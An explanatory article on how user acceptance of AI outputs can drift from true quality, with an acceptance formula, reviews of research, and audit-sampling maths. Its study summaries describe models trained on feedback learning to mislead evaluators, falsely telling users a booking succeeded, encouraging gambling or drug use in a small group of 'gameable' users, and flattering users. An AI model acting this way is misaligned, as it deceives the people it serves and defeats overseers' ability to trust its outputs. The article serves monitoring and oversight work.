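# Detecting when user acceptance stops tracking true quality, without routine ground truth

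## What user acceptance measures and what it leaves hidden

User acceptance is a common measure of how well an AI system works. An acceptance signal is any user action that the company operating the system counts as approval of an output, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, keeping a suggested edit or leaving without complaining. These signals cost almost nothing to collect, arrive quickly and cover far more outputs than experts could examine.

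The operator wants to know an output's true quality, meaning whether a competent judge with full information and enough time would find that it does what it should. Engineers call a trustworthy verdict of this kind ground truth, and most operators don't routinely have it. Acceptance can stop tracking quality without any change in the acceptance figures.

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a week, and the operator's dashboard has shown users accepting 80% of them for months. This does not show that quality has held steady.

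### What operators count as acceptance

Only 1–3% of users give explicit ratings by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). If the same share of answers were rated, the example assistant would receive between 1,000 and 3,000 ratings a week, and the rest of its answers would have none.

So operators also use implicit signals, which are actions users take for their own reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers recorded emoji reactions and requests to regenerate a response, and trained models to predict such signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports whether the coding agent's edits persist in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes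 counting the characters that programmers both accept and keep, since people often accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat the copying of a response as the product of two yes-or-no variables: whether the user likes the response and whether the user is disposed to act on it. A copy appears in the log only when both are true, so a satisfied user who does nothing looks the same in the log as a dissatisfied one. The disposition to act also varies by task, because people copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a turn of open conversation, however much they enjoyed it. If the example assistant's traffic drifted from factual questions towards chat, an acceptance rate based on copying would fall even though quality had not changed. Counting silence as acceptance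 creates the opposite error, because a user who gives up and closes the window is counted as satisfied.

### Why users accept bad answers and reject good ones

Often the user cannot tell whether the output is correct. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who lacked the knowledge to spot errors in complex code, committed code that appeared to work, and discovered the faults only when the program ran. In other cases the user could check the output, but doing so takes a lot of effort. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews research finding that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check, and that they overestimate what language models know.

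Users may also check work less when it looks finished. Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude and found that when Claude produced an artifact such as code or a document, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. These users were not necessarily careless, since they may have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague, and neither would appear in the conversation.

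Tone also affects approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement kept 81.9% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet participants who discussed policy topics with the accurate version rated it lower on respect and satisfaction than every other version. The study shows that approval responds to something other than accuracy, but it does not show anyone preferring a wrong answer to a right one, because the accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the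 flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Users may also accept flawed output because of the effort needed to repair it. A user who sees that a summary omits a point may keep it anyway because adding the point isn't worth the time. That decision can be sensible even though the summary is still bad.

Users reject good outputs for equally ordinary reasons. A correct answer may be unwelcome, or the user may have wanted something else. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, points out that even a model with perfect knowledge could not always predict what a programmer will do next, so a faultless code suggestion can still interrupt someone with a different plan.

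### The acceptance formula

Four quantities describe the situation:

- **a**, the acceptance rate: the share of all outputs that users accept.
- **q**, the share of good outputs: the fraction of all outputs that are truly good.
- **s**, the good-acceptance rate: the share of truly good outputs that users accept.
- **f**, the false-acceptance rate: the share of truly bad outputs that users accept.

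The operator normally observes only a. To connect it to the others, suppose the assistant gives N answers. Of these, q·N are good, and users accept a share s of them, which makes q·s·N accepted good answers. The remaining (1 − q)·N are bad, and users accept a share f of those, which makes (1 − q)·f·N accepted bad answers. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

a = q·s + (1 − q)·f

Epidemiologists have long used the same equation for imperfect diagnostic tests. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the true share of sick people replaces q, and the rate of positive results replaces a. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines the positive predictive value as the probability that someone who tests positive is sick. The equivalent here is the share of accepted answers that are good, q·s / a.

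Now consider two worlds in which the example assistant might be operating.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good outputs (q) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Good-acceptance rate (s) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-acceptance rate (f) | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Accepted good answers per week | 72,000 | 54,000 |
| Accepted bad answers per week | 8,000 | 26,000 |
| Acceptance rate (a) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are good | 90% | 67.5% |

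If the assistant moved from World A to World B, users would accept more than three times as many bad answers, but the acceptance rate on the dashboard would stay at 0.80. If quality had fallen from 0.80 to 0.60 while users judged as before, acceptance would have dropped to 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70, and somebody would probably have noticed. But f, the share of bad answers that users accept, also rose by 0.25. Since 40% of answers are now bad, this added 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 to acceptance, which exactly offset the drop.

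If a is 0.80 and s is 0.90, any q from 0 to about 0.89 satisfies the formula for some possible value of f. If s can vary too, every q from 0 to 1 is possible, because the formula is one equation with three unknowns. Collecting more answers doesn't help, since they only make the estimate of a more precise. Acceptance alone therefore cannot identify quality, and every check on quality must add outside information or an assumption about s and f.

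### Constant gaps and growing gaps

An acceptance rate can be a poor estimate of quality and still be a good guide to changes in it. The formula can be rearranged as a = f + q·(s − f). If s stays at 0.90 and f at 0.40, each 10-point fall in q lowers acceptance by 5 points. Acceptance understates the fall but moves in the right direction, and an operator who knew s and f could solve for q.

The move from World A to World B is a growing gap because the relation between acceptance and quality has changed. Divergence means a change that leaves acceptance carrying less information, or different information, about true quality. In World A, s exceeds f by 0.50, and in World B by 0.25, so the same fall in quality would move the dashboard half as far in World B. If s equals f, users accept good and bad outputs equally often, and acceptance carries no information about quality.

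Either the outputs or the people who accept them can cause acceptance to stop tracking quality, and the remedies differ. Training on acceptance, for example, can change the outputs so that bad ones become harder to recognise or more pleasant to read.

A reward signal is a number that a training process assigns to a model's output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Jain gives a simple version for code suggestions: 0.75 if the user accepts, −0.25 if the user rejects, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p exceeds 25%. This formula doesn't include true quality. For a bad suggestion, p is the false-acceptance rate. In World A that rate is 0.40, so a bad suggestion still earns 0.15 on average, and training would favour showing it over showing nothing.

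The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model produces three possible outputs with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and produces the third only 2% of the time. The reward mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature on which the third output scores very high, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, the reward looks trustworthy because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. But training that maximises it will settle on the third output, and average acceptability will fall from about 0.74 to 0.40. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further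 optimisation of the proxy stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

GitHub originally tuned its Copilot completions for the highest possible acceptance rate, then concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. At Cursor, which makes Composer, part of the model's training reward came from the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues found that training had pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. They caught the problem because they were also monitoring how often the model made edits. In chat assistants, thumbs-up data can similarly favour agreeable responses, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges.

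A rising acceptance rate does not by itself indicate a problem. Jain reports that a new model trained on acceptance made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, most of the gain came from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected, which may well be what programmers wanted.

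Users can also change while the outputs stay the same. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories declined over the period, so the rise probably doesn't reflect general leniency. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. But they did not measure code quality, and careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code were improving.

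In the extreme case, users stop checking. New users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If a dashboard counts those approvals as acceptance, s and f both equal 1 for these sessions.

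The share of bad answers that users accept, f, can also rise without any individual changing. Suppose that experts accept 15% of bad answers and novices accept 65%, and that each group receives half of the bad answers. Then f is 0.40, as in World A. If the experts leave, f becomes 0.65, as in World B. In real data, changes in who gives ratings are rarely easy to separate from changes in the models. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, and found a growing share with the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They could not tell how much of the growth came from changes in the models and how much from changes in the raters. For instance, as models fail less often at basic tasks, fewer people may send ordinary complaints, and the remaining ratings will over-represent troubled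 conversations.

### What can fill the gap

Five kinds of evidence can provide information that acceptance does not. Expert audits, in which qualified people closely examine a random sample of outputs, estimate q directly. Known-answer items, which the operator mixes into normal work and for which the right answer or planted fault is already known, estimate s and f. Disagreement among independent measures, such as users, automated tests and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), can put limits on q, provided the measures are not all wrong on the same outputs. Delayed outcomes, such as a reverted code change or a reopened support case, reveal part of the term (1 − q)·f, the bad outputs that users accepted. Changes in the make-up of accepted outputs, such as their length or topic, estimate none of the unknowns but can indicate that s and f may have changed.

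All of this evidence is subject to chance variation. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. In the code-review study, approval of Copilot's pull requests rose by 9.1 points between reviewers' earlier and later reviews, with an interval from 5.8 to 12.3. For another agent, Devin, the rise was 3.8 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 8.3. That interval includes zero, so the Devin data are compatible with no change. Confidence intervals account only for sampling variation. For the example dashboard, treating the 100,000 answers as independent, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100,000), or about a quarter of a percentage point either way. The operator therefore knows the acceptance rate very precisely but still cannot tell World A from World B.

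A false alarm is a warning that goes off when nothing has changed. A common monitoring rule raises a warning when a figure lands more than three standard deviations (a measure of ordinary scatter) from its usual average. A stable, normally distributed figure does this by chance with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 readings, according to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*. One weekly chart would therefore give about one false alarm every seven years, but an operator who watches 50 independent weekly charts, split by language, product and type of user, should expect one about every seven weeks. Wider limits would make false alarms rarer but delay warnings of a real decline.

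## Studies that measured approval and correctness side by side

In a few experiments, researchers recorded people's approval of AI outputs and also established whether those outputs were correct. A paired label is a trustworthy verdict on an output that a user has accepted or rejected. With enough paired labels, one can calculate s, the acceptance rate for good outputs, and f, the acceptance rate for bad ones.

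### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

Companies often choose between versions of a customer-service agent by simulation. One language model plays the customer, another grades the transcripts, and the company releases the version with the better grades. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether good grades mean the agent did what the customer needed. Its main tasks came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline requests with a mostly automatic check of whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database, however pleasant the conversation was.

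Three people rated 150 conversation transcripts from 1 to 7, without knowing which agent had produced them or whether it had succeeded. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as satisfied. Forty conversations met that standard, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so a satisfied rating did not help predict whether the agent had succeeded.

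The same figures give s and f. A failure rate of 57.3% means 86 failures and 64 successes. The raters were satisfied with 23 of the 86 failures, so f is 26.7%, and with 17 of the 64 successes, so s is 26.6%. Because the two rates are nearly equal, approval carries almost no information about success.

Bodhwani and colleagues also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful conversation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. Perfect ratings would score 1, and random ratings would score 0.5. The panel scored 0.44, so the failed conversation got the higher rating slightly more often. With only 150 transcripts, though, 0.44 is too close to 0.5 to show that the raters preferred failures.

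For a yes-or-no signal such as a thumbs-up, the AUC depends only on s and f. The good output wins outright if the user accepts it and rejects the bad one, which has probability s(1 − f). The two tie if the user accepts both or rejects both, which has probability sf + (1 − s)(1 − f). Adding half of the second quantity to the first gives

AUC = ½ + (s − f)/2

The AUC is 0.75 in World A, where s is 0.90 and f is 0.40, and about 0.63 in World B, where f is 0.65.

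The raters also scored each conversation for respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, but none of these scores correlated more than weakly with success. The scores mostly rose and fell together, so they probably reflect one general impression of whether the conversation went well.

With only 40 satisfied conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 73%, which rules out a strong link between satisfaction and success but not a weak one. In a second test, on maths tutoring, 12 of the 31 conversations (39%) that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer, compared with the 20% ceiling that Bodhwani and colleagues consider acceptable. Satisfied people therefore often had wrong answers, but determining whether satisfaction was informative would require the failure rate among all the tutoring conversations.

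The customer-service raters were also reading other people's conversations, and a real customer knows more about what they came for. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), two people and an automated judge rated the work of computer-using agents from outside the conversation. A simulated user with the full description of the need separated successes from failures better than they did. This is some evidence that knowing the need matters, so live customers might do better than the panel, at least when they can see the failure. Bodhwani and colleagues did not test live customers.

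### Breaking an agent on purpose

If satisfaction tracks quality, it should fall when researchers weaken an agent. Bodhwani and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations with identical instructions and tools, changing only settings such as the maximum reply length, number of steps and number of errors allowed. Three configurations were good, five were middling, and four had such tight limits that they could hardly finish a task.

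Average success fell from 0.66 in the good group to 0.05 in the degraded group, but the human panel's average rating fell only from about 3.8 to 3.3 on the 7-point scale. A manager who saw that half-point drop would have had little reason to suspect that the agent's success had fallen almost to zero.

The drop still had some meaning, however. Three of the four degraded versions received the three lowest human ratings of all 12, presumably because people notice replies that break off in the middle. The fourth, which was limited to six steps per conversation, completed none of its tasks, yet its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest. The panel missed this failure, which was visible only in the result. Each reply read well, but the conversation ended before the agent had done anything.

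These averages are based on roughly a dozen conversations per version. The panel's sample also included conversations with agents the researchers had deliberately broken, so its 57.3% failure rate doesn't measure how often a normal agent fails.

### What a better-informed judge could and could not do

An LLM judge did much better than the panel when it could see the agent's tool calls, the commands an agent uses to look up or change records. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this on a wider set of 25 agent configurations, built from 14 models by six companies, and about 3,700 transcripts. Agents failed 40.2% of the tasks overall and 20.0% of those in conversations the judge accepted. The judge's AUC was 0.73.

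The researchers then gave a model the customer's view, without the tool calls or the task description, and asked how the conversation felt. Its AUC was 0.49, probably because an agent can tell a customer that it has changed a booking when it hasn't, and only somebody who can see the commands will know. But the better-informed judge also had different instructions, which gave priority to company policy and to whether the agent had resolved the task, so access to evidence may not explain the whole difference.

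Satisfaction scores from the grader with the customer's view differed by 1.2 points between anxious and sceptical simulated customers, even though agents succeeded equally often with both groups.

The better-informed judge was more useful for comparing agents than for checking single conversations. Its ranking of the 25 configurations had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by true success, where 1 would mean an identical order. This can happen because, under the acceptance formula a = f + q·(s − f), agents with a higher q get a higher average grade as long as s exceeds f and both stay about the same across agents. Averaging over many conversations removes most of the noise.

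Small differences in s and f between agents are enough to make a judge misrank two agents with similar success rates. When the rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, the judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of 87 pairs (confidence interval 12% to 50%). It did so in less than 1% of pairs that were further apart. Favouritism is one source of differences in s and f. Relative to a judge from OpenAI, the Claude judge favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points on the 7-point scale.

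Satisfaction alone was less reliable, even for large differences. A configuration of Qwen3-32B succeeded on 37% of tasks and one of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 75%, but the grader with the customer's view scored them almost the same, at 5.60 and 5.53. An operator comparing this month's version with last month's is usually looking for a small difference, and even the better judge was often wrong about those.

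### Training a model on human judgements

Approval can stop being informative when developers train a model to win it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human judgements of outputs, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

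The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers and compared evaluations of each model before and after training.

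| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | f before training | f after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated f only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the values would be comparable. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

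A rough calculation suggests that most of the rise in approval came from people accepting more wrong programs. A later check put the starting programming model's accuracy at about 35%, so about 65% of its programs were wrong. Applied to that 65%, the 18.3-point rise in f adds about 12 points to approval, out of a total rise of 14.3 points.

This could happen in programming because of how the model was rewarded. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own simple tests. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

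As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and f increased far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A challenge to the reading results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found serious faults in the reading task. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The language model was given only the beginning of the story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so in those cases it could only learn to argue well for a guess.

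Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preferences setting with a newer model, the full story and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the original experiment probably exaggerated how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators don't have time to read everything either.

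The criticism also has limits. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The flaw they found was milder in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

Their findings undermine the claim that standard RLHF normally has this effect, but not the measurements of what the evaluators did. Whatever made the trained models so persuasive, people who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers than before. For an operator trying to detect such a change, the experiment is still a real example of approval rising while correctness stayed the same. It is also relevant to production systems, which have faults in their training code too.

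Without the time limits, evaluators would probably have caught more errors, for example if they had been given an hour per question. But most users spend much less than three minutes considering an answer before they press a button.

### Training on simulated users

Paid evaluators are usually strangers to the model, which knows nothing about them. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a model can learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train on users' own ratings. (Micah Carroll is also an author of the critique of the reading experiment.)

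A language model played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both groups, and repeated the process. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and behaved well in most of the test situations.

In one of these situations, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to earn poor ratings, and after a few rounds of training the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

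In another situation, which resembled therapy, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use, while the others rewarded sensible advice. The researchers called the first group gameable. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

At first, the model could easily tell gameable users from the others because their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues then removed that clue. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to use that instead. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of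 those with the others, so it still distinguished the groups but made many mistakes.

Public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip.

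The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The simulated booking tool failed every time, which real ones do not. In a third situation, about advice on risky choices, users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful option, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how common such targeting is, but it does show that a training method can find a small group of users from their ratings alone, without anyone intending it. Milder problems have since appeared with real users, including the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 and the coding model at Cursor that learned to avoid risky edits.

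### People who follow wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied people using a fixed AI model. Participants solved seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

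People consulted it on about half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so f is high here but still lower than s.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant changed people's answers, because it includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the assistant's effect. People working alone got 45.8% of problems right. With the assistant available, they got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, even though people ignored the assistant on nearly half of those problems.

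Access to the assistant also raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased, so asking users how sure they felt would not have exposed the problem.

Two further studies changed the conditions. One limited half its participants to 30 seconds per problem. The other offered half its participants a small payment for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. The rates below cover only problems where people consulted the assistant. The last row gives the panel's rates from GAUGE for comparison.

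| Study and condition | s | f | s − f (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |
| Bodhwani and colleagues, human panel | 26.6% | 26.7% | −0.1 |

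Under the time limit, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, but Shaw and Nave found no statistically reliable evidence that the limit changed how selective people were. Payment and feedback had a much clearer effect. With them, the gap between how often people followed correct answers and how often they followed wrong ones rose from about 8 points to about 35, although the assistant behaved the same way for both groups.

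If half of the assistant's answers are correct, users accept about 84% of all answers without payment and feedback, and about 75% with them. The users who accepted fewer answers judged them more accurately. An operator who improved users' checking in this way would see acceptance fall and might conclude that the product had become worse.

The exact rates will not carry over to ordinary use. Shaw and Nave picked puzzles that people often get wrong, and their assistant was wrong about half the time, always giving the most tempting wrong answer. People may check more carefully when they know the subject or have something to lose. Participants in the third study also learned moments later whether an answer was right, which most users never do.

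### Three patterns of divergence

In these experiments approval and correctness separate in three different ways, and no single check would catch all of them.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, f rose. Before training, people rejected most of the wrong programs, and afterwards they accepted nearly half of them. This looks like progress on a dashboard because acceptance goes up. To detect the rise, an operator has to measure f at two times on outputs of similar difficulty. Looking only at rejected outputs or complaints won't help, because the additional errors are among the accepted outputs.

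In the work by Williams and colleagues, the damage was concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose the example assistant begins to give only bad answers to 2% of its users, and those users accept every one. If they previously resembled everyone else, the share of good answers falls from 80% to zero in their group but only to 78.4% overall, while overall acceptance rises from 80% to 80.4%. The operator sees only the slight rise in acceptance. To find the problem, the operator needs results for separate groups of users, but may not know in advance which groups to separate.

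In GAUGE, the panel's approval carried almost no information about correctness from the start, so this is not divergence in the strict sense, which would require a change. A single sample of outputs labeled for both approval and correctness would reveal the problem, but past acceptance rates alone cannot, however many years they cover.

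## Expert audits of a small random sample

A few hundred expert audits are enough to distinguish World A from World B, which 100,000 acceptance signals a week cannot do. For this to work, the operator must decide in advance how likely each output is to be sampled.

### Why the draw must be random

Suppose the operator draws n of the week's N answers, each with the same chance, n/N, of being drawn. Each bad answer scores 1 and each good one 0, and the sample's average score estimates the share of bad answers. A bad answer adds 1/n to that average if it is drawn, which happens with probability n/N, so its expected contribution is 1/N. Summed over all the bad answers, these contributions equal their true share, 1 − q. The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means that any one sample may give a figure that is too high or too low, but over repeated samples the estimates average out to the true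 share.

This argument doesn't depend on what users do, as long as their acceptance doesn't influence which answers the experts see. Users could accept everything, or even prefer bad answers, and the estimate would still centre on the true value.

Suppose an operator audits only rejected answers, perhaps because complaints already arrive in a queue. Users reject 20,000 answers a week in both World A and World B, but 12,000 of those are bad in World A and 14,000 are bad in World B. The audit would show the bad share of rejected answers rising from 60% to 70%, while the total number of bad answers doubled from 20,000 to 40,000. Users accepted 18,000 of the 20,000 additional bad answers, so the audit would not sample them.

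Auditing only accepted answers works better here, since the bad share of those answers would jump from 10% to 32.5%, but it still doesn't give q. In World A, such an audit shows that 72% of all answers are good and accepted, and 8% are bad and accepted. The 20% that users rejected could be all good or all bad, so q could lie anywhere from 72% to 92%.

| Where the sample comes from | What the audit estimates | Does it recover q, s and f? |
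|---|---|---|
| All outputs, ignoring acceptance | Share of outputs that are good | q only |
| All outputs, with acceptance looked up afterwards | Share good, and acceptance among good and bad outputs | All of them |
| Accepted outputs only | Share of accepted outputs that are good, q·s / a | None of them |
| Rejected outputs only | Share of rejected outputs that are good, q·(1 − s) / (1 − a) | None of them |
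| Separate samples of accepted and rejected outputs, weighted by a and 1 − a | Same as a sample of all outputs with acceptance looked up | All of them |

In World A, 400 audits would find about 320 good answers and 80 bad ones. The 95% margin is about ±3.9 percentage points for q, which uses all 400 audits, ±3.3 for s, which uses only the good answers, and ±10.7 for f, which uses only the bad ones.

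An audit with a specific purpose can sample from only some of the responses. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in physical settings respond to risk, had two experts grade 400 responses, all from cases where the model had already chosen the expected type of reaction. Of these, 193 (48%) passed. The nearly even split was useful for testing automated judges, but 48% is not the pass rate for all the responses the models gave.

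### How many audits an operator needs

If a share p of outputs is bad, the 95% margin from n audits is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 10% of 400 audited outputs are bad, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or about ±2.9 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

The total number of outputs does not appear in the formula, so 400 audits are about as informative for 10 million answers as for 100,000. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that automated researchers could generate experiments and code faster than people can review them. That would make it hard for a company to have a person check everything, but the company could still estimate its overall error rate with the same number of audits. Each audit may take longer if the outputs become more complex.

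Detecting a change takes more audits than measuring a level, because both measurements are uncertain. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of audits needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the bad shares before and after, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 audits in each period. With 400 in each, the operator would detect the rise only about 57% of the time. A rise from 10% to 12% would need about 3,800 in each.

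An operator who audits 100 answers a week needs nearly seven weeks after the change to collect 680 audited answers. If the new version was bad from its first day, users of the example assistant would have received almost 700,000 answers from it by then.

When experts find no faults, the margin formula gives zero, which is wrong. The rule of three instead puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n audits without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent audits find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. So 300 audits without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which for the example assistant means 1,000 bad answers a week.

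Rare faults are harder to catch with a small sample. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of including none of these errors. Auditors would need to check about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Oversampling a risky group

An operator who knows where serious faults are likely can audit more outputs there. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

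Suppose 2% of the example assistant's answers go to a group the operator worries about, such as people asking about medication. A simple random sample of 400 answers would contain about eight from this group, too few to judge their quality reliably. The operator instead audits 100 answers from this group and 300 from everyone else.

| | Risky 2% | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the week | 2,000 | 98,000 |
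| Answers audited | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 | 1 in 327 |
| Bad answers found | 60 | 30 |
| Estimated bad answers in the week | 1,200 | 9,800 |

The experts found 90 bad answers in 400, or 22.5%, but the sample heavily overrepresents risky users, so the overall rate has to be estimated differently. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each audited answer as the number of answers it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. A bad answer from the risky group counts as 20, and a bad answer from anyone else counts as about 327. The weighted total is 11,000 bad answers out of 100,000, or 11%.

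The margin on the overall rate is slightly wider, at ±3.3 points compared with ±3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. But the operator also learns that about 60% of the risky group's answers are bad, give or take 10 points. With eight audits of that group, the margin would have been about ±34 points.

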